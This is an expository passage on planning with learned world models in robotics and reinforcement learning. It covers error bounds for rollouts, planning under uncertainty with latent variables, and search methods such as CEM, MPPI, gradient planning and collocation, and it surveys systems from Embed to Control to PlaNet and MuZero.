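An early error in a rollout affects every later prediction, but two simple assumptions let us bound the accumulated error. Suppose the predictor's one-step error is at most $e$ for any state and action. Suppose also that the true dynamics have a Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that if the agent takes the same action in two states a distance $d$ apart, the next states are at most $Ld$ apart.

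Let $E_k$ be the distance between the predicted and the true state after $k$ steps. The rollout starts from the true state, so $E_0 = 0$. At each later step the predictor starts from a state that is already wrong by $E_k$, which the dynamics can stretch to at most $L E_k$. It then adds a new error of at most $e$. Therefore

$$E_{k+1} \le L E_k + e .$$

This gives $E_1 \le e$, then $E_2 \le e(1 + L)$, and after $H$ steps

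$$E_H \le e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1} \qquad (L \neq 1).$$

For $L = 1$ the sum is simply $eH$. With a one-step error of $e = 0.01$, the limits are:

| Stretching factor $L$ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

The predictor is equally accurate over one step in all three rows. Whether a long rollout is usable depends on whether the system damps small differences, as a ball at the bottom of a bowl does, or amplifies them, as a pencil standing on its tip does.

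Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same bound for random dynamics. They measure the error as the average distance probability would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. They also show that $L$ can be the smaller of the real dynamics' constant and the model's, so they recommend training models with a small constant. This helps only up to a point, because too small a constant increases $e$. For example, if the real dynamics move two states from 1 unit apart to 1.1 apart, and the model can never put them more than 0.9 apart, at least one of the two predictions must be wrong by 0.1 or more.

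The planner adds up costs over the whole rollout, so the errors add up too. Even with $L = 1$, the error limits $e, 2e, 3e, \dots$ sum to $eH(H+1)/2$, which grows with the square of the horizon $H$. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this quadratic growth a major issue in model learning.

The bound is a worst case, reached only if the model makes a full-size error at every step, always in the direction that the dynamics stretch most. Asadi and colleagues show that this can happen when the dynamics are deterministic and linear, but errors usually point in different directions and partly cancel. With $L = 1$ and independent errors of size 0.01 that average to zero, the typical error after 50 steps is about 0.07, while the worst case is 0.50.

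The bound is too optimistic in another respect when the model is learned. It requires $e$ to hold for every state and action, whereas the error measured in training is an average over recorded data. A planner that searches for unusually low costs may well reach states and actions where the error is much larger than that average.

Replanning resets $E_k$ to zero, or at least to the encoder's error, each time the agent observes the world. This is how the toy cart recovered from a gust of wind. An agent that replans at every step can therefore act for hours on a model whose rollouts are useless after 50 steps, if good first actions depend only on the near future.

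But replanning corrects the state, not the model. It works when the agent can still undo the effects of its last action. Suppose the cart approaches the wall at 1 m/s, and the model assumes braking of 2 m/s² when the real brakes manage only 1 m/s². The planner can put off braking until 0.25 m before the safety margin, but the real cart needs 0.5 m to stop, so it crosses the margin at about 0.7 m/s. Each new observation shows the cart moving faster than predicted, but by then no allowed action can stop it in time.

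### When one action can have several outcomes

LeCun first describes Mode-2 for a deterministic world, where taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state. He does this to keep the explanation simple, and says that the real world is likely to be somewhat unpredictable. In an unpredictable world, a model that predicts only one future can make errors that no amount of data will correct.

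Suppose a pedestrian in the middle of the road is about to step one metre to the left or one metre to the right, with equal chance. A model trained to minimise squared error chooses the predicted position $m$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12 (m+1)^2 + \tfrac12 (m-1)^2 = m^2 + 1,$$

so it predicts $m = 0$. It places the pedestrian in the middle, which is the one place where the pedestrian will not be. An approaching car can pass on the left, pass on the right or brake. Let a collision cost 100 and the delay from braking cost 1.

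| Action | Cost in the model | True average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | 0 | 50 |
| Pass on the right | 0 | 50 |
| Brake | 1 | 1 |

The planner passes on one side and hits the pedestrian half the time. The model has reported the average position correctly, but the cost of the average outcome is not the average of the costs. A planner facing uncertainty should minimise the average:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{H} C(s_k) + F(s_H)\right],$$

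where $C$ is the cost of a state, $F$ is the terminal cost and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the futures that could follow the actions. Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, state the same rule in terms of reward and define a world model from the start as a distribution over next states.

In a deterministic world, the cost function only has to rank outcomes correctly, but when outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the costs matter too. If a collision had a cost of 1.5 instead of 100, it would still be the worst outcome, but passing on one side would have an average cost of 0.75, and the planner would prefer it to braking.

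*MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) compared planning with the average predicted future against averaging the cost over many possible futures. A simulated robot had to get past an obstacle, and hidden randomness could send it above or below the obstacle for the same action. The model predicted a weighted mixture of 12-step futures. The robot collided in 55.6% of trials when the planner used only the mean of that mixture, and in 0.25% when the planner averaged the cost over samples from the full mixture. The trained model was the same in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from how the planner used its predictions.

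Planning with a wide margin of uncertainty around a single prediction is safer than using the mean alone, but wasteful. In the same experiment, a model that predicted one broad bell curve caused no collisions, but its routes were about 25% longer because it spread probability over the empty space between the two real possibilities. In a separate test of prediction, one bell curve was as accurate as the mixture when the two possibilities nearly overlapped.

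#### The latent variable $z$

LeCun's answer is to give the predictor an extra input, $s' = \mathrm{Pred}(s, a, z)$, where $z$ stands for whatever the agent can't know in advance. For a car coming to a fork in the road, $z = 0$ could mean that it takes the left branch and $z = 1$ the right. During training, the outcome is available. The system finds the value of $z$ that best explains it,

$$\check z = \arg\min_z D\big(s', \mathrm{Pred}(s, a, z)\big),$$

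with $D$ a measure of prediction error, and then improves the prediction for that value. One setting of $z$ can therefore specialise in left turns and another in right turns, and the model no longer has to average them.

The latent variable $z$ must carry little information. If $z$ were as large as the state, the predictor could copy it to the output and explain every outcome perfectly without learning anything about the world. LeCun proposes making $z$ discrete, low-dimensional, sparse or noisy, but says he doesn't know which will work best.

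During planning the outcome hasn't happened yet, so the agent samples $z$ from a distribution and simulates a future for each sample. LeCun says there is no conceptual difference between an action and a latent variable, since the agent must explore both, but in practice the agent chooses only the action. A planner that minimised cost over both would therefore assume that the pedestrian always steps out of its way. Planning for the worst value of $z$ instead gives the caution of robust MPC, which LeCun recommends for opponents in games.

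With $k$ possible values of $z$ at each step, there are $k^t$ possible futures after $t$ steps, so 3 values per step give 59,049 futures over 10 steps. LeCun suggests pruning this tree, as game-playing programs do, or sampling from it. A hundred samples often give a decent estimate of an average, but they have a 37% chance of missing an event with a probability of 1 in 100, such as a collision. He also suggests penalising the variance of the cost so that the agent avoids gambles. He acknowledges that his paper doesn't describe a way to explore the values of $z$ systematically.

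Optimising one fixed sequence of actions for all futures also makes the situation look worse than it is. A driver can slow down, see which way the pedestrian goes and pass on the free side, but a fixed sequence can't depend on what the driver sees. Replanning lets the agent react once it has seen the pedestrian move, but the planner still evaluates the original sequence as if the agent couldn't.

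LeCun lists seven sources of uncertainty. The world may be random, chaotic or only partly observable, the sensors may miss part of it, the encoder may leave out something necessary, and the model may be too simple or have too little training data. A latent variable can represent which way a pedestrian will step because the training data contain steps in both directions. But if the data never contained an action, every future sampled for it may be wrong in the same way, so the latent variable cannot be used to detect the error.

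### Joint-embedding planners that predict more than one future

Most planners built on JEPA still work without $z$. In January 2026 Huang described them as "uniformly based on deterministic predictors", and in July *Branch-JEPA* (Song, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that most JEPA predictors still return a single future. A single future is adequate when the camera captures everything relevant and nothing else moves, as in many of the benchmarks. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) gives a household example where it fails. If the fridge was usually on the robot's right in the training data, a deterministic model predicts that turning right will bring the fridge into view, even in a kitchen where it is on the left.

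Several groups proposed probabilistic versions in 2026. Huang's variational JEPA replaces the single prediction with a distribution over latent states, and a Bayesian extension multiplies this distribution by a second one that expresses a goal or a physical constraint. The only experiment used a small linear system with a noisy distractor. The learned representation ignored the distractor, but the experiment did not test planning. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) is close to LeCun's design, with a predictor that takes $z$ as an input, but applies it to filling in hidden parts of images.

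Song and colleagues' predictor returns a fixed number of possible futures, each with a probability. On recorded city traffic, their six-branch model kept 10.3% more distinct futures than a model of the same size that predicted one latent state and branched only when turning that state into a path. These results are for forecasts of road users' movements, so they don't establish that a car planning with those forecasts would drive better.

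The possibilities a model predicts at each step must also fit together over time. Huang trained a model on videos of an object that might turn up, turn down or go straight. When the model sampled a possibility independently at each frame, 99.6% of its predicted paths switched between possibilities at least once, although each individual frame looked plausible. A planner relying on such predictions would prepare, for example, for a pedestrian who keeps jumping from one side of the road to the other. Sampling one possibility for the whole path removed the switching.

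Feng and colleagues use uncertainty to decide where a robot should look. Their model generates several futures for each candidate plan, and the planner gives a bonus to plans whose futures differ, since a hidden goal is likely to be somewhere the robot hasn't yet seen. This raised success by up to 22% over LeWorldModel, a deterministic planner. LeCun instead proposes penalising variance, but he means variance in how bad the outcome will be, whereas Feng and colleagues reward variance in what the robot will see. An agent needs the bonus when searching a kitchen for a fridge and the penalty when driving past a pedestrian. Neither method specifies how to weigh the two when looking is dangerous.

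The largest tests of planning come from Hu and colleagues, who change the cost as well as the predictor. They train the predictor to remove noise from a future latent state, given the present and a short sequence of actions. To score a plan, they add noise to the latent state $g$ of the goal and measure how well the predictor recovers it:

$$E(a \mid g) = \sum_{\tau} \lambda_\tau \, \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon} \big\| f(g_\tau, \tau \mid c, a) - g \big\|^2 .$$

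Here $g_\tau$ is the goal with noise $\epsilon$ added at level $\tau$, $c$ is the recent context, $f$ is the predictor and $\lambda_\tau$ weights each level. If the actions can lead to the goal, the predictor moves the noisy version back towards it and the error is small. With suitable weights, the sum of the errors over all noise levels bounds how improbable the goal is under those actions. At the highest level the noise hides the goal completely, so the best prediction is the average future. The error is then the squared distance between the average future and the goal, which is the objective that deterministic planners use.

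A test of this used a wall with two identical-looking door slots, only one of them open. The goal lay just beyond the wall, between the slots. A plan aimed at either slot ends beyond the wall or against it, and the average of those two endings is further from the goal than a stop at the wall directly opposite the goal. The distance cost therefore favours stopping at the wall, which can never reach the goal. DINO-WM reached the goal in 38% of 50 trials, while the new predictor reached it in 42% with the distance cost and 86% with the full noise-based cost. The noise-based cost had no advantage over the distance cost when the robot could be certain which slot was open, but its advantage grew to 12, 31 and 44 percentage points as the odds moved to 90, 70 and 50%.

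The new method also helped on less artificial tasks. On 1,011 simulated robot-arm tasks with a goal image, it completed 46%, against 27% for a deterministic predictor with the same encoder, data and training budget. The change in the cost function accounted for 14 points of the 19-point gain, and this part of the gain was largest where the predicted futures disagreed most. On a real arm, the new method completed 85 of 100 trials, against 60. On the standard wall and block-pushing benchmarks, where the actions largely determine the result, it did about as well as DINO-WM and took much less time.

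A cost based on the probability of reaching the goal does not account for what happens when the agent misses it. In the wall test, a wrong guess only left the robot against a wall. For the car, a plan that reaches the destination on time with probability 0.9 and otherwise hits someone would score better than one that does so with probability 0.8 and otherwise arrives late. Avoiding pedestrians therefore still requires a separate cost for harm, averaged over the possible futures.

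## How does the planner find a good sequence of actions?

LeCun left the search method open in 2022 but suggested gradients as one possibility. He has since co-written several papers on gradient planners, but most planners that use learned world models still sample action sequences at random and refine the best ones. A robot with a good model may still miss its goal because of a poor search, so the choice of search also matters when judging models.

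Every method below looks for actions that give a low predicted cost $J$. To keep the formulas short, we assume the cost depends only on the last predicted state, so $J = C(s_H)$. This is often the case when the agent has to reach a goal image.

### Following the gradient

Gradient planning is the method that improved the toy cart's plan. Starting from a trial sequence, often a random one, the computer repeatedly moves each action a small step $\eta$ down the gradient of the cost:

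$$a_k \leftarrow a_k - \eta\, \frac{\partial J}{\partial a_k}.$$

The derivative for action $a_k$ has to pass back through every later step of the rollout:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial a_k} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial s_H}\; A_{H-1}\, A_{H-2} \cdots A_{k+1}\; B_k .$$

Here $A_j$ is the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives) of the predictor's output with respect to the state at step $j$, and $B_k$ is its Jacobian with respect to the action at step $k$. With a horizon of 50, the first action's derivative contains 49 factors $A_j$. If each factor multiplies the gradient's length by 1.1, the first action's gradient is about 107 times as large as the last one's. If each multiplies it by 0.9, the first action's gradient is about 1/175 as large. A step size that suits one end of the plan is therefore far too large or too small for the other. The planner in *Semantic World Models* (2025) caps the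 length of the whole gradient before each step, which prevents huge jumps but doesn't correct this imbalance.

A gradient of a reasonable size can still point the wrong way. If a robot's planned path never touches the block it has to push, small changes to the path don't move the block, so a cost based on the block's position doesn't change. When the path does make contact, the gradient jumps. In *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020), Bharadhwaj, Xie and Shkurti steered a simulated mass past obstacles. Pure gradient planning got stuck once they made the contacts ten times stiffer, even though it had the exact dynamics. A common remedy is to improve several random action sequences separately and use the best. *Gradient-based Planning with World Models* (2023), which LeCun co-wrote, does this but still names local minima as the method's main weakness.

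Learned models make matters worse, because training optimizes for accurate predictions, not smooth derivatives. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, retrained DINO-WM on recorded transitions after nudging the actions and latent states in the direction that most increased the prediction error. This smoothed the cost surface and raised success in a simulated maze from 68% to 98%. The sampling method described next reached 92% and took about ten times as long. Retraining on the true outcomes of the planner's own plans helped much less. It left success at 76% on Push-T, where a pusher has to slide a T-shaped block into a target pose, so more data alone evidently doesn't make the gradients useful.

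### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method (CEM) needs no derivatives. It keeps a bell curve for every action in the plan, with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and repeats four steps:

1. Sample $N$ action sequences, $a^{(j)} = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon^{(j)}$, where $\epsilon^{(j)}$ is standard normal noise and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.
2. Roll each sequence out and compute its cost.
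3. Keep the $K$ cheapest sequences, called the elites.
4. Set $\mu$ to the mean of the elites and $\sigma$ to their standard deviation.

Take a plan with a single action and the cost $(a-3)^2$. Suppose the first round draws six samples and keeps two.

| Sample | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 36 | 16 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The elites are 2 and 4, so the new mean is 3 and the new spread is 1. The best action is also 3, although the planner has not sampled it.

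That round was lucky because it included the sample at 4. Without it, the elites would have been 1 and 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 0.5. The best action would then be three standard deviations from the mean, and only about one sample in 740 would land beyond it. CEM can recover from this over several rounds, but if the spread shrinks faster than the mean moves, the search settles on the wrong action. Many planners therefore set a minimum spread or, like Hu and colleagues, mix the new mean and spread with the old ones.

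An early ranking mistake can also affect the rest of the search. Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026), in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, replaced only the first set of elites with the sequences that did best in the simulator, and had the model rank all later samples as usual. This correction lowered the true cost of the final plan in all 12 combinations of task and training run.

Averaging the elite action sequences can produce a bad plan when there are two good routes. If half of the sequences pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their mean runs into it. Usually one side gains a majority by chance and later rounds converge on it, but the search may end before this happens.

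CEM also performs poorly when there are many action dimensions. Each rollout gives it one number, whereas a gradient has an entry for every coordinate of every action. In Bharadhwaj and colleagues' simulation with softer contact, CEM's reward dropped sharply as the number of action dimensions rose from 2 to 20, while gradient planning's reward did not.

The planner's success depends heavily on how its sampled actions vary over time. DINO-WM's predictor reads five motor commands at a time, but its standard CEM planner draws each command independently. Independent commands mostly cancel out, so if each has a spread of 1, the average of five has a spread of only 0.45. In the Push-T training data, where neighbouring commands resemble each other, that average has a spread of 0.89. Most of the planner's samples are therefore jitter. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026),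 Yin, Xie and colleagues instead drew one command per predictor step and repeated it five times. Across three tasks and three models, this reduced failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, without changing the models, cost functions or number of rollouts.

The search therefore caused at least 55% of the original failures, though the lower 95% confidence limit is 38%. Ranking world models by planning success partly measures how well the chosen search suits each model. The gain also depended on the wider exploration. When Yin and colleagues started the held commands at a spread of 0.45 for one of the models, the improvement disappeared.

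iCEM, a popular variant of CEM, draws noise that changes slowly over time, carries elites over from one round to the next and executes the best sequence found instead of the mean. *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020), which introduced it, reports that a simulated humanoid learned to stand up with only 45 rollouts per decision. Results on learned latent models are mixed. In *Search or Scoring?* (2026), iCEM raised DINO-WM's Push-T successes from 62 to 71 of 96, but in *Skill-JEPA* (2026) it did worse than plain CEM on most tasks for the same number of model evaluations. In Yin and colleagues' tests, slowly changing noise alone raised one model's maze successes from 83 to 94 of 96 but cut its Push-T successes from 62 to 53, so it can't be recommended as a general fix.

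### Model predictive path integral control

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also samples around a current plan, but every sample contributes to the next one. *Sampling at Scale* (2026) gives the plain form, written here with a temperature $\lambda$:

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-J_j/\lambda)}{\sum_i \exp(-J_i/\lambda)}, \qquad a_k \leftarrow a_k + \sum_j w_j\, \epsilon_k^{(j)} .$$

Here $J_j$ is the cost of sample $j$, and $\epsilon_k^{(j)}$ is the noise added to action $k$ in that sample. Suppose three samples cost 1, 2 and 4, and $\lambda = 1$. Their weights are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If their noise changed the first push by 0.5, −0.2 and −1, the new plan raises that push by about 0.27, because the lowest-cost sample has the most weight.

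The temperature sets how selective the average is. At $\lambda = 10$ the same weights are 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28, so good and bad samples largely cancel. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the lowest-cost sample gets almost all the weight, and the other rollouts are wasted. Doubling every cost has the same effect as halving $\lambda$, so rescaling the costs means retuning the temperature. CEM avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of the samples. But MPPI in this form never narrows its noise, so it can't collapse onto a bad plan as early as CEM can.

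*Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (2017) derives the exponential weights by making the distribution of sampled controls as close as possible to an ideal one that favours low costs. The full weight, given in *Soft MPCritic* (2026), includes a term that corrects for sampling around the current plan instead of around zero. Simple implementations omit this term.

### Counting model calls

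A sampling planner calls the predictor once per sample, per step of the horizon, per round of refinement. With 300 samples, a horizon of 5 and 30 rounds, one plan takes

$$300 \times 5 \times 30 = 45{,}000$$

calls. A graphics card can process the 300 samples together, but the 5 steps and 30 rounds have to run in order, which leaves 150 consecutive passes through the network. Doubling the horizon doubles the calls and also doubles the number of actions to search over, so in practice it often calls for more samples as well.

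Gao, Yang and Kingston (2026), in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models*, measured how CEM performs with fewer resources. They used DINO-WM and counted successes on 50 problems in each of two tasks.

| Samples × rounds | Predictor calls per plan | Push-T successes | Rope-shaping successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 5 | 750 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 × 5 | 2,500 | 21 | 3 |
| 300 × 10 | 15,000 | 43 | 17 |
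| 300 × 30 | 45,000 | 46 | 23 |

At the largest budget, the median planning time for a solved Push-T problem was 13 seconds with the model running at reduced numerical precision and 46 seconds at full precision. MPPI solved 45 Push-T problems, close to CEM's result, but only 10 of the rope problems.

Gradients can save many model calls. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so Cai and colleagues count one gradient evaluation as three rollouts, which makes 100 gradient steps on a single five-step plan equivalent to 1,500 calls. In a dough-shaping problem with 48 action variables, *Learned Differentiable Physics for Planning with and Designing Deformable-manipulation Tools* (2026) reports that gradient planning converged in 2.7 seconds, using the equivalent of 78 rollouts. CEM matched that result in 9 of 20 runs after 3,201 rollouts and 58 seconds, and in 7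 runs it still hadn't after twice as many rollouts. But these searches began from a plan only about 5 mm off the target shape, where poor local minima are less of a danger.

Planners can also combine the two methods. Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave each CEM sample a gradient step before choosing the elites, and their planner got past the stiff obstacles that had stopped planning with gradients alone. Cai and colleagues tested whether gradient steps help more than extra samples, using 52 trained models and equal budgets. On ten models chosen because gradients had greatly lowered the predicted cost, gradient steps raised the average return by 67.8 points, on tasks where returns usually run from 0 to 1,000. The average gain on the other 42 models was 0.2. The largest gains came on simulated humanoids and dogs, which have the most joints to control. Despite the equal budgets, a decision took 41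 milliseconds with gradients and 8 without, because gradient steps have to run one after another.

### Planning the states as well as the actions

The long chain of Jacobians arises because the planner treats only the actions as unknowns and computes each state from the one before. *Collocation*, a standard technique in trajectory optimisation, makes the intermediate states unknowns too:

$$\min_{s,\,a} \; \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big\| \mathrm{Pred}(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \big\|^2, \qquad s_0 \text{ fixed}, \quad s_H = g .$$

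The plan starts at the current state and ends at the goal $g$ by construction, but at first it may violate the dynamics. Suppose a robot moves by exactly the size of each push and has to get from 0 to 2 in two pushes. A plan might place the middle state at 1.5 and set the pushes to 1 and 0.5. The second push fits, but the first one reaches only 1, which leaves a gap of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.25. The optimiser can close the gap by changing the first push, the middle state or both. Each penalty term involves only neighbouring states, so the computer can evaluate all the terms at once and no derivative has to cross the whole horizon.

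Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* that, for linear dynamics, the steepest curvature of the ordinary problem can grow exponentially with the horizon, while that of the collocation problem stays below a fixed bound. For a state that grows by a factor of 1.1 per step over 50 steps, with actions that add directly to it, the formulas give more than 22,000 for the ordinary problem and less than 20 for collocation. Steep curvature forces gradient steps to be small, so this is a large advantage. But speed also depends on the flattest directions, which the bound doesn't cover.

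Rybkin, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Latent-Space Collocation*, applied collocation to learned latent states with a planner called LatCo. It outperformed methods that optimise only actions on tasks with sparse rewards and distant goals. Collocation can still fail when the intermediate states settle on a straight line through a wall, where no small change reduces the penalty. The optimiser can also exploit errors in the predictor. Psenka and colleagues found that a tiny, meaningless change to a latent state could make the predictor output the goal from almost anywhere.

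Their planner, GRASP, addresses both. It minimises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big\| \mathrm{Pred}(\bar s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \big\|^2 + \gamma \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big\| \mathrm{Pred}(\bar s_t, a_t) - g \big\|^2 ,$$

where the bar means that the computer treats that state as a constant when it takes derivatives. The optimiser therefore can't tamper with the predictor's input. The second sum, weighted by $\gamma$, draws every prediction towards the goal, because without it the plan would have little reason to leave its current path. GRASP also adds random noise to the intermediate states at each step, which can shake them off a line through a wall.

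Psenka and colleagues prove that no differentiable loss can ignore the state derivatives and still have exactly the physically consistent plans as its minima. GRASP, which removes these derivatives, therefore pauses every 100 steps, recomputes the states with a real rollout and takes some ordinary gradient steps on the actions. On Push-T at a horizon of 40, success was 59.0% with this correction and 1.6% without it. Restoring the state derivatives reduced success from 59.0% to 46.6%, and removing the noise reduced it to 54.8%.

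The main comparison used 500 Push-T problems at each horizon, counted in motor commands. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Horizon | CEM | Gradient planning | LatCo | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4 | 51.0 | 15.0 | 59.0 |
| 50 | 30.2 | 37.6 | 4.2 | 43.4 |
| 60 | 7.2 | 16.4 | 2.0 | 26.2 |
| 80 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 10.4 |

At a horizon of 50, GRASP's median time for a solved problem was 15 seconds, against 96 seconds for CEM. At a horizon of 20, CEM succeeded more often, with a rate of 96.0% against 89.2% for GRASP. GRASP is the better search method for long plans, but nine out of ten plans at the longest horizon still failed. The test counted a plan as successful if it reached the goal inside the learned model, without executing it in the simulator, so the results measure search but don't show how many of the successful plans would have worked when executed.

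### Searching a tree

When an agent has only a few possible actions, such as the toy cart's three pushes, it can arrange its plans in a tree. Plans that begin the same way share their first predictions. Checking all 27 three-step plans separately takes 81 predictor calls, but the tree takes only 3 + 9 + 27 = 39. For long plans, the tree is still far too large to complete, so Monte Carlo tree search, which is used in programs that play Go, expands branches that look good or that it has rarely tried.

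Tree search can also handle continuous actions if the planner samples a few at each branch. Gao and colleagues repeatedly picked a random point in a simplified version of the latent space and extended the branch nearest to it, which spreads the tree into unexplored regions. A second method divided that space into cells and favoured those visited less often. Both methods finished with a short round of CEM. On Push-T, the second method solved 49 of 50 problems with a median of 2,819 predictor calls, while CEM alone solved 46 with 45,000.

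The difference was clearest on a real robot arm that had to go around a block before pushing it back. The cost stays flat during the detour, so CEM and MPPI often stalled, and each solved 5 of 10 such problems. The two tree planners solved 9 and 8. These results suggest that the tree planners do better on this task, but ten problems per method are too few to measure the gap precisely.

### From one plan to the next

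After acting, the agent can start its next search from the previous plan by dropping the actions it has executed, shifting the rest forward and filling the empty places at the end, usually with zeros. If the toy cart planned 1, 0, −1 and executed the first push, the new search starts from 0, −1, 0. *Learning Sampling Distributions for Model Predictive Control* (2022) explains that a controller needs a good first guess, or *warm start*, because it can never finish the optimisation in real time. A policy can also supply that guess, as LeCun proposed, or replace the search.

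Not all planners use warm starts. The planner in *Bilinear World Models* (2026) begins each search from a mean of zero, and Gao and colleagues also restart every time, to keep model errors from accumulating. Restarting takes more computation per plan, but an old mistake can't bias the new search.

Real actions also have limits, and most planners enforce them by clipping. If the cart's pushes can't exceed 1, a sampled push of 1.4 becomes 1. Gradient planners clip after each gradient step. Push-T doesn't clip actions, which hurt a planner that executes its single best sample when Yin and colleagues held each command for five steps. Its successes fell from 52 to 34 of 96. On the tasks they examined closely, 35% of its planned moves were larger than anything in the training data, compared with less than 1% for CEM, which executes an average.

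Finally, the engineer must decide how much of each plan to execute. Cai and colleagues' planner executes one action and replans. The planner in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) executes two short blocks of actions. The standard DINO-WM controller for Push-T executes the whole plan before observing the result, and makes at most three attempts. The extra attempts can make up for poor search as well as an inaccurate model. On the wall and maze tasks, the standard planner had failed in 179 of 600 episodes after one plan, but in only 33 after three.

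Frequent replanning requires more computation. A plan of five predictor steps covers 25 motor commands. An agent that executes all 25 before replanning makes 45,000 predictor calls over that period, while one that replans after every predictor step makes 225,000.

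## How was planning first combined with learned latent dynamics?

A system called Embed to Control planned in learned latent states in 2015, seven years before LeCun's paper. It encoded camera images as latent states, learned dynamics that were roughly linear around each state, and planned with LQR. It could balance a simulated pole on a cart and steer a two-link arm, but Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) note in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* that such methods proved hard to scale up. Most systems that did scale up learned what to aim for from *rewards*, numbers that the environment returns after each action and that the agent tries to maximise.

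### Planning over pixels and over measurements

In 2017 Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine published a planner for a real robot arm, using an approach later known as visual foresight. Their network predicted how the camera image would change if the arm made a given series of movements. A user marked a pixel on an object and its destination, and the planner looked for movements that would probably carry the pixel there. The robot learned from its own pushes and needed no rewards. But the network had to generate a short video for every candidate plan. Hafner and colleagues describe the tasks in this line of work as grasping and pushing with a simple gripper.

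PETS, by Kurtland Chua and colleagues (2018), planned with CEM using measured states, such as joint angles and velocities, rather than images. Its main contribution was a defence against model exploitation. PETS trains several networks on different samples of the same data, and each network predicts a range of next states. The width of the range represents randomness in the world, while differences between the networks' predictions indicate a lack of data. The planner averages the predicted reward over rollouts through different networks.

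Suppose an untried movement would earn a reward of 2, and a familiar one earns 4. Four networks predict 2 for the untried movement, but the fifth wrongly predicts 10. A planner using only the fifth network would choose the untried movement. PETS would average all five predictions, get 3.6, and choose the familiar one. Averaging protects against such errors only while the networks make different mistakes. PETS also still needed someone to measure the state.

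### PlaNet: searching in a latent space

PlaNet, short for Deep Planning Network, learned from images but planned without generating any. Hafner and colleagues gave it a latent state with two parts:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad s_t \sim p(s_t \mid h_t).$$

The deterministic part $h_t$ carries information across many steps, such as where a cart was before it left the picture. The random part $s_t$ lets one action have several outcomes. Removing the deterministic part hurt performance on all tasks, and without the random part the agent didn't learn at all. Hafner and colleagues suggest that the randomness may also give plans a safety margin, because a planner can easily exploit the errors of a purely deterministic model.

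Training minimises, on average over latent states sampled from the encoder $q$,

$$\sum_t \Big[ -\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, s_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, s_t) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(s_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\big\|\,p(s_t \mid h_t)\big) \Big].$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction of the image $o_t$, and the second penalises poor prediction of the reward $r_t$. The third measures how far the predictor's estimate, made without $o_t$, is from the encoder's estimate, made with it. The planner uses only the predicted rewards, so the agent doesn't need the image-generating network after training.

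At every decision, CEM ran ten rounds, each scoring 1,000 sequences of 12 actions and keeping the best 100, for a total of 120,000 predictor calls. PlaNet had no policy or value function. It began with five episodes of random actions, then alternated between training the model and planning with it to collect more data. An agent that instead collected all its data with random actions failed to learn three of the six test tasks.

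The table compares PlaNet with D4PG, which learns a policy from images without a model, and with the same CEM search run in the true simulator. The maximum score is 1,000.

| Method | Episodes of training | Cartpole | Reacher | Cheetah | Finger | Cup | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG | 100,000 | 862 | 967 | 524 | 985 | 980 | 968 |
| PlaNet | 1,000 | 821 | 832 | 662 | 700 | 930 | 951 |
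| CEM in the true simulator | 0 | 850 | 964 | 656 | 825 | 993 | 994 |

PlaNet came close to D4PG on most tasks with a hundredth of the episodes. On the finger task, in which a simulated finger spins an object, the planner scored 825 against D4PG's 985 even with perfect dynamics, so the search or the 12-step horizon must have limited its score. Hafner and colleagues proposed learning a value function to estimate the rewards beyond the horizon. Their next system, Dreamer, kept the latent model but trained a policy inside it instead of searching at every step.

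### MuZero: a model that predicts only what the search needs

MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2020, dropped image reconstruction. Its encoder turns a game position into a latent state, and its predictor advances that state one move at a time. Along the rollout, the model outputs the reward, the value of the position, and a policy. Training fits these outputs to recorded play, with the policy imitating the moves favoured by the tree search. The predicted latent state doesn't have to resemble the board or match the encoding of the next position. MuZero reached top-level play in Go, chess and shogi although its search had no access to the rules, and it also learned to play Atari video games.

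This kind of search is hard to apply to robots. A simulated dog from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), a standard set of simulated robots, needs 38 continuous commands at each step. Even with only three settings per command, each step would have more than a billion billion possible combinations.

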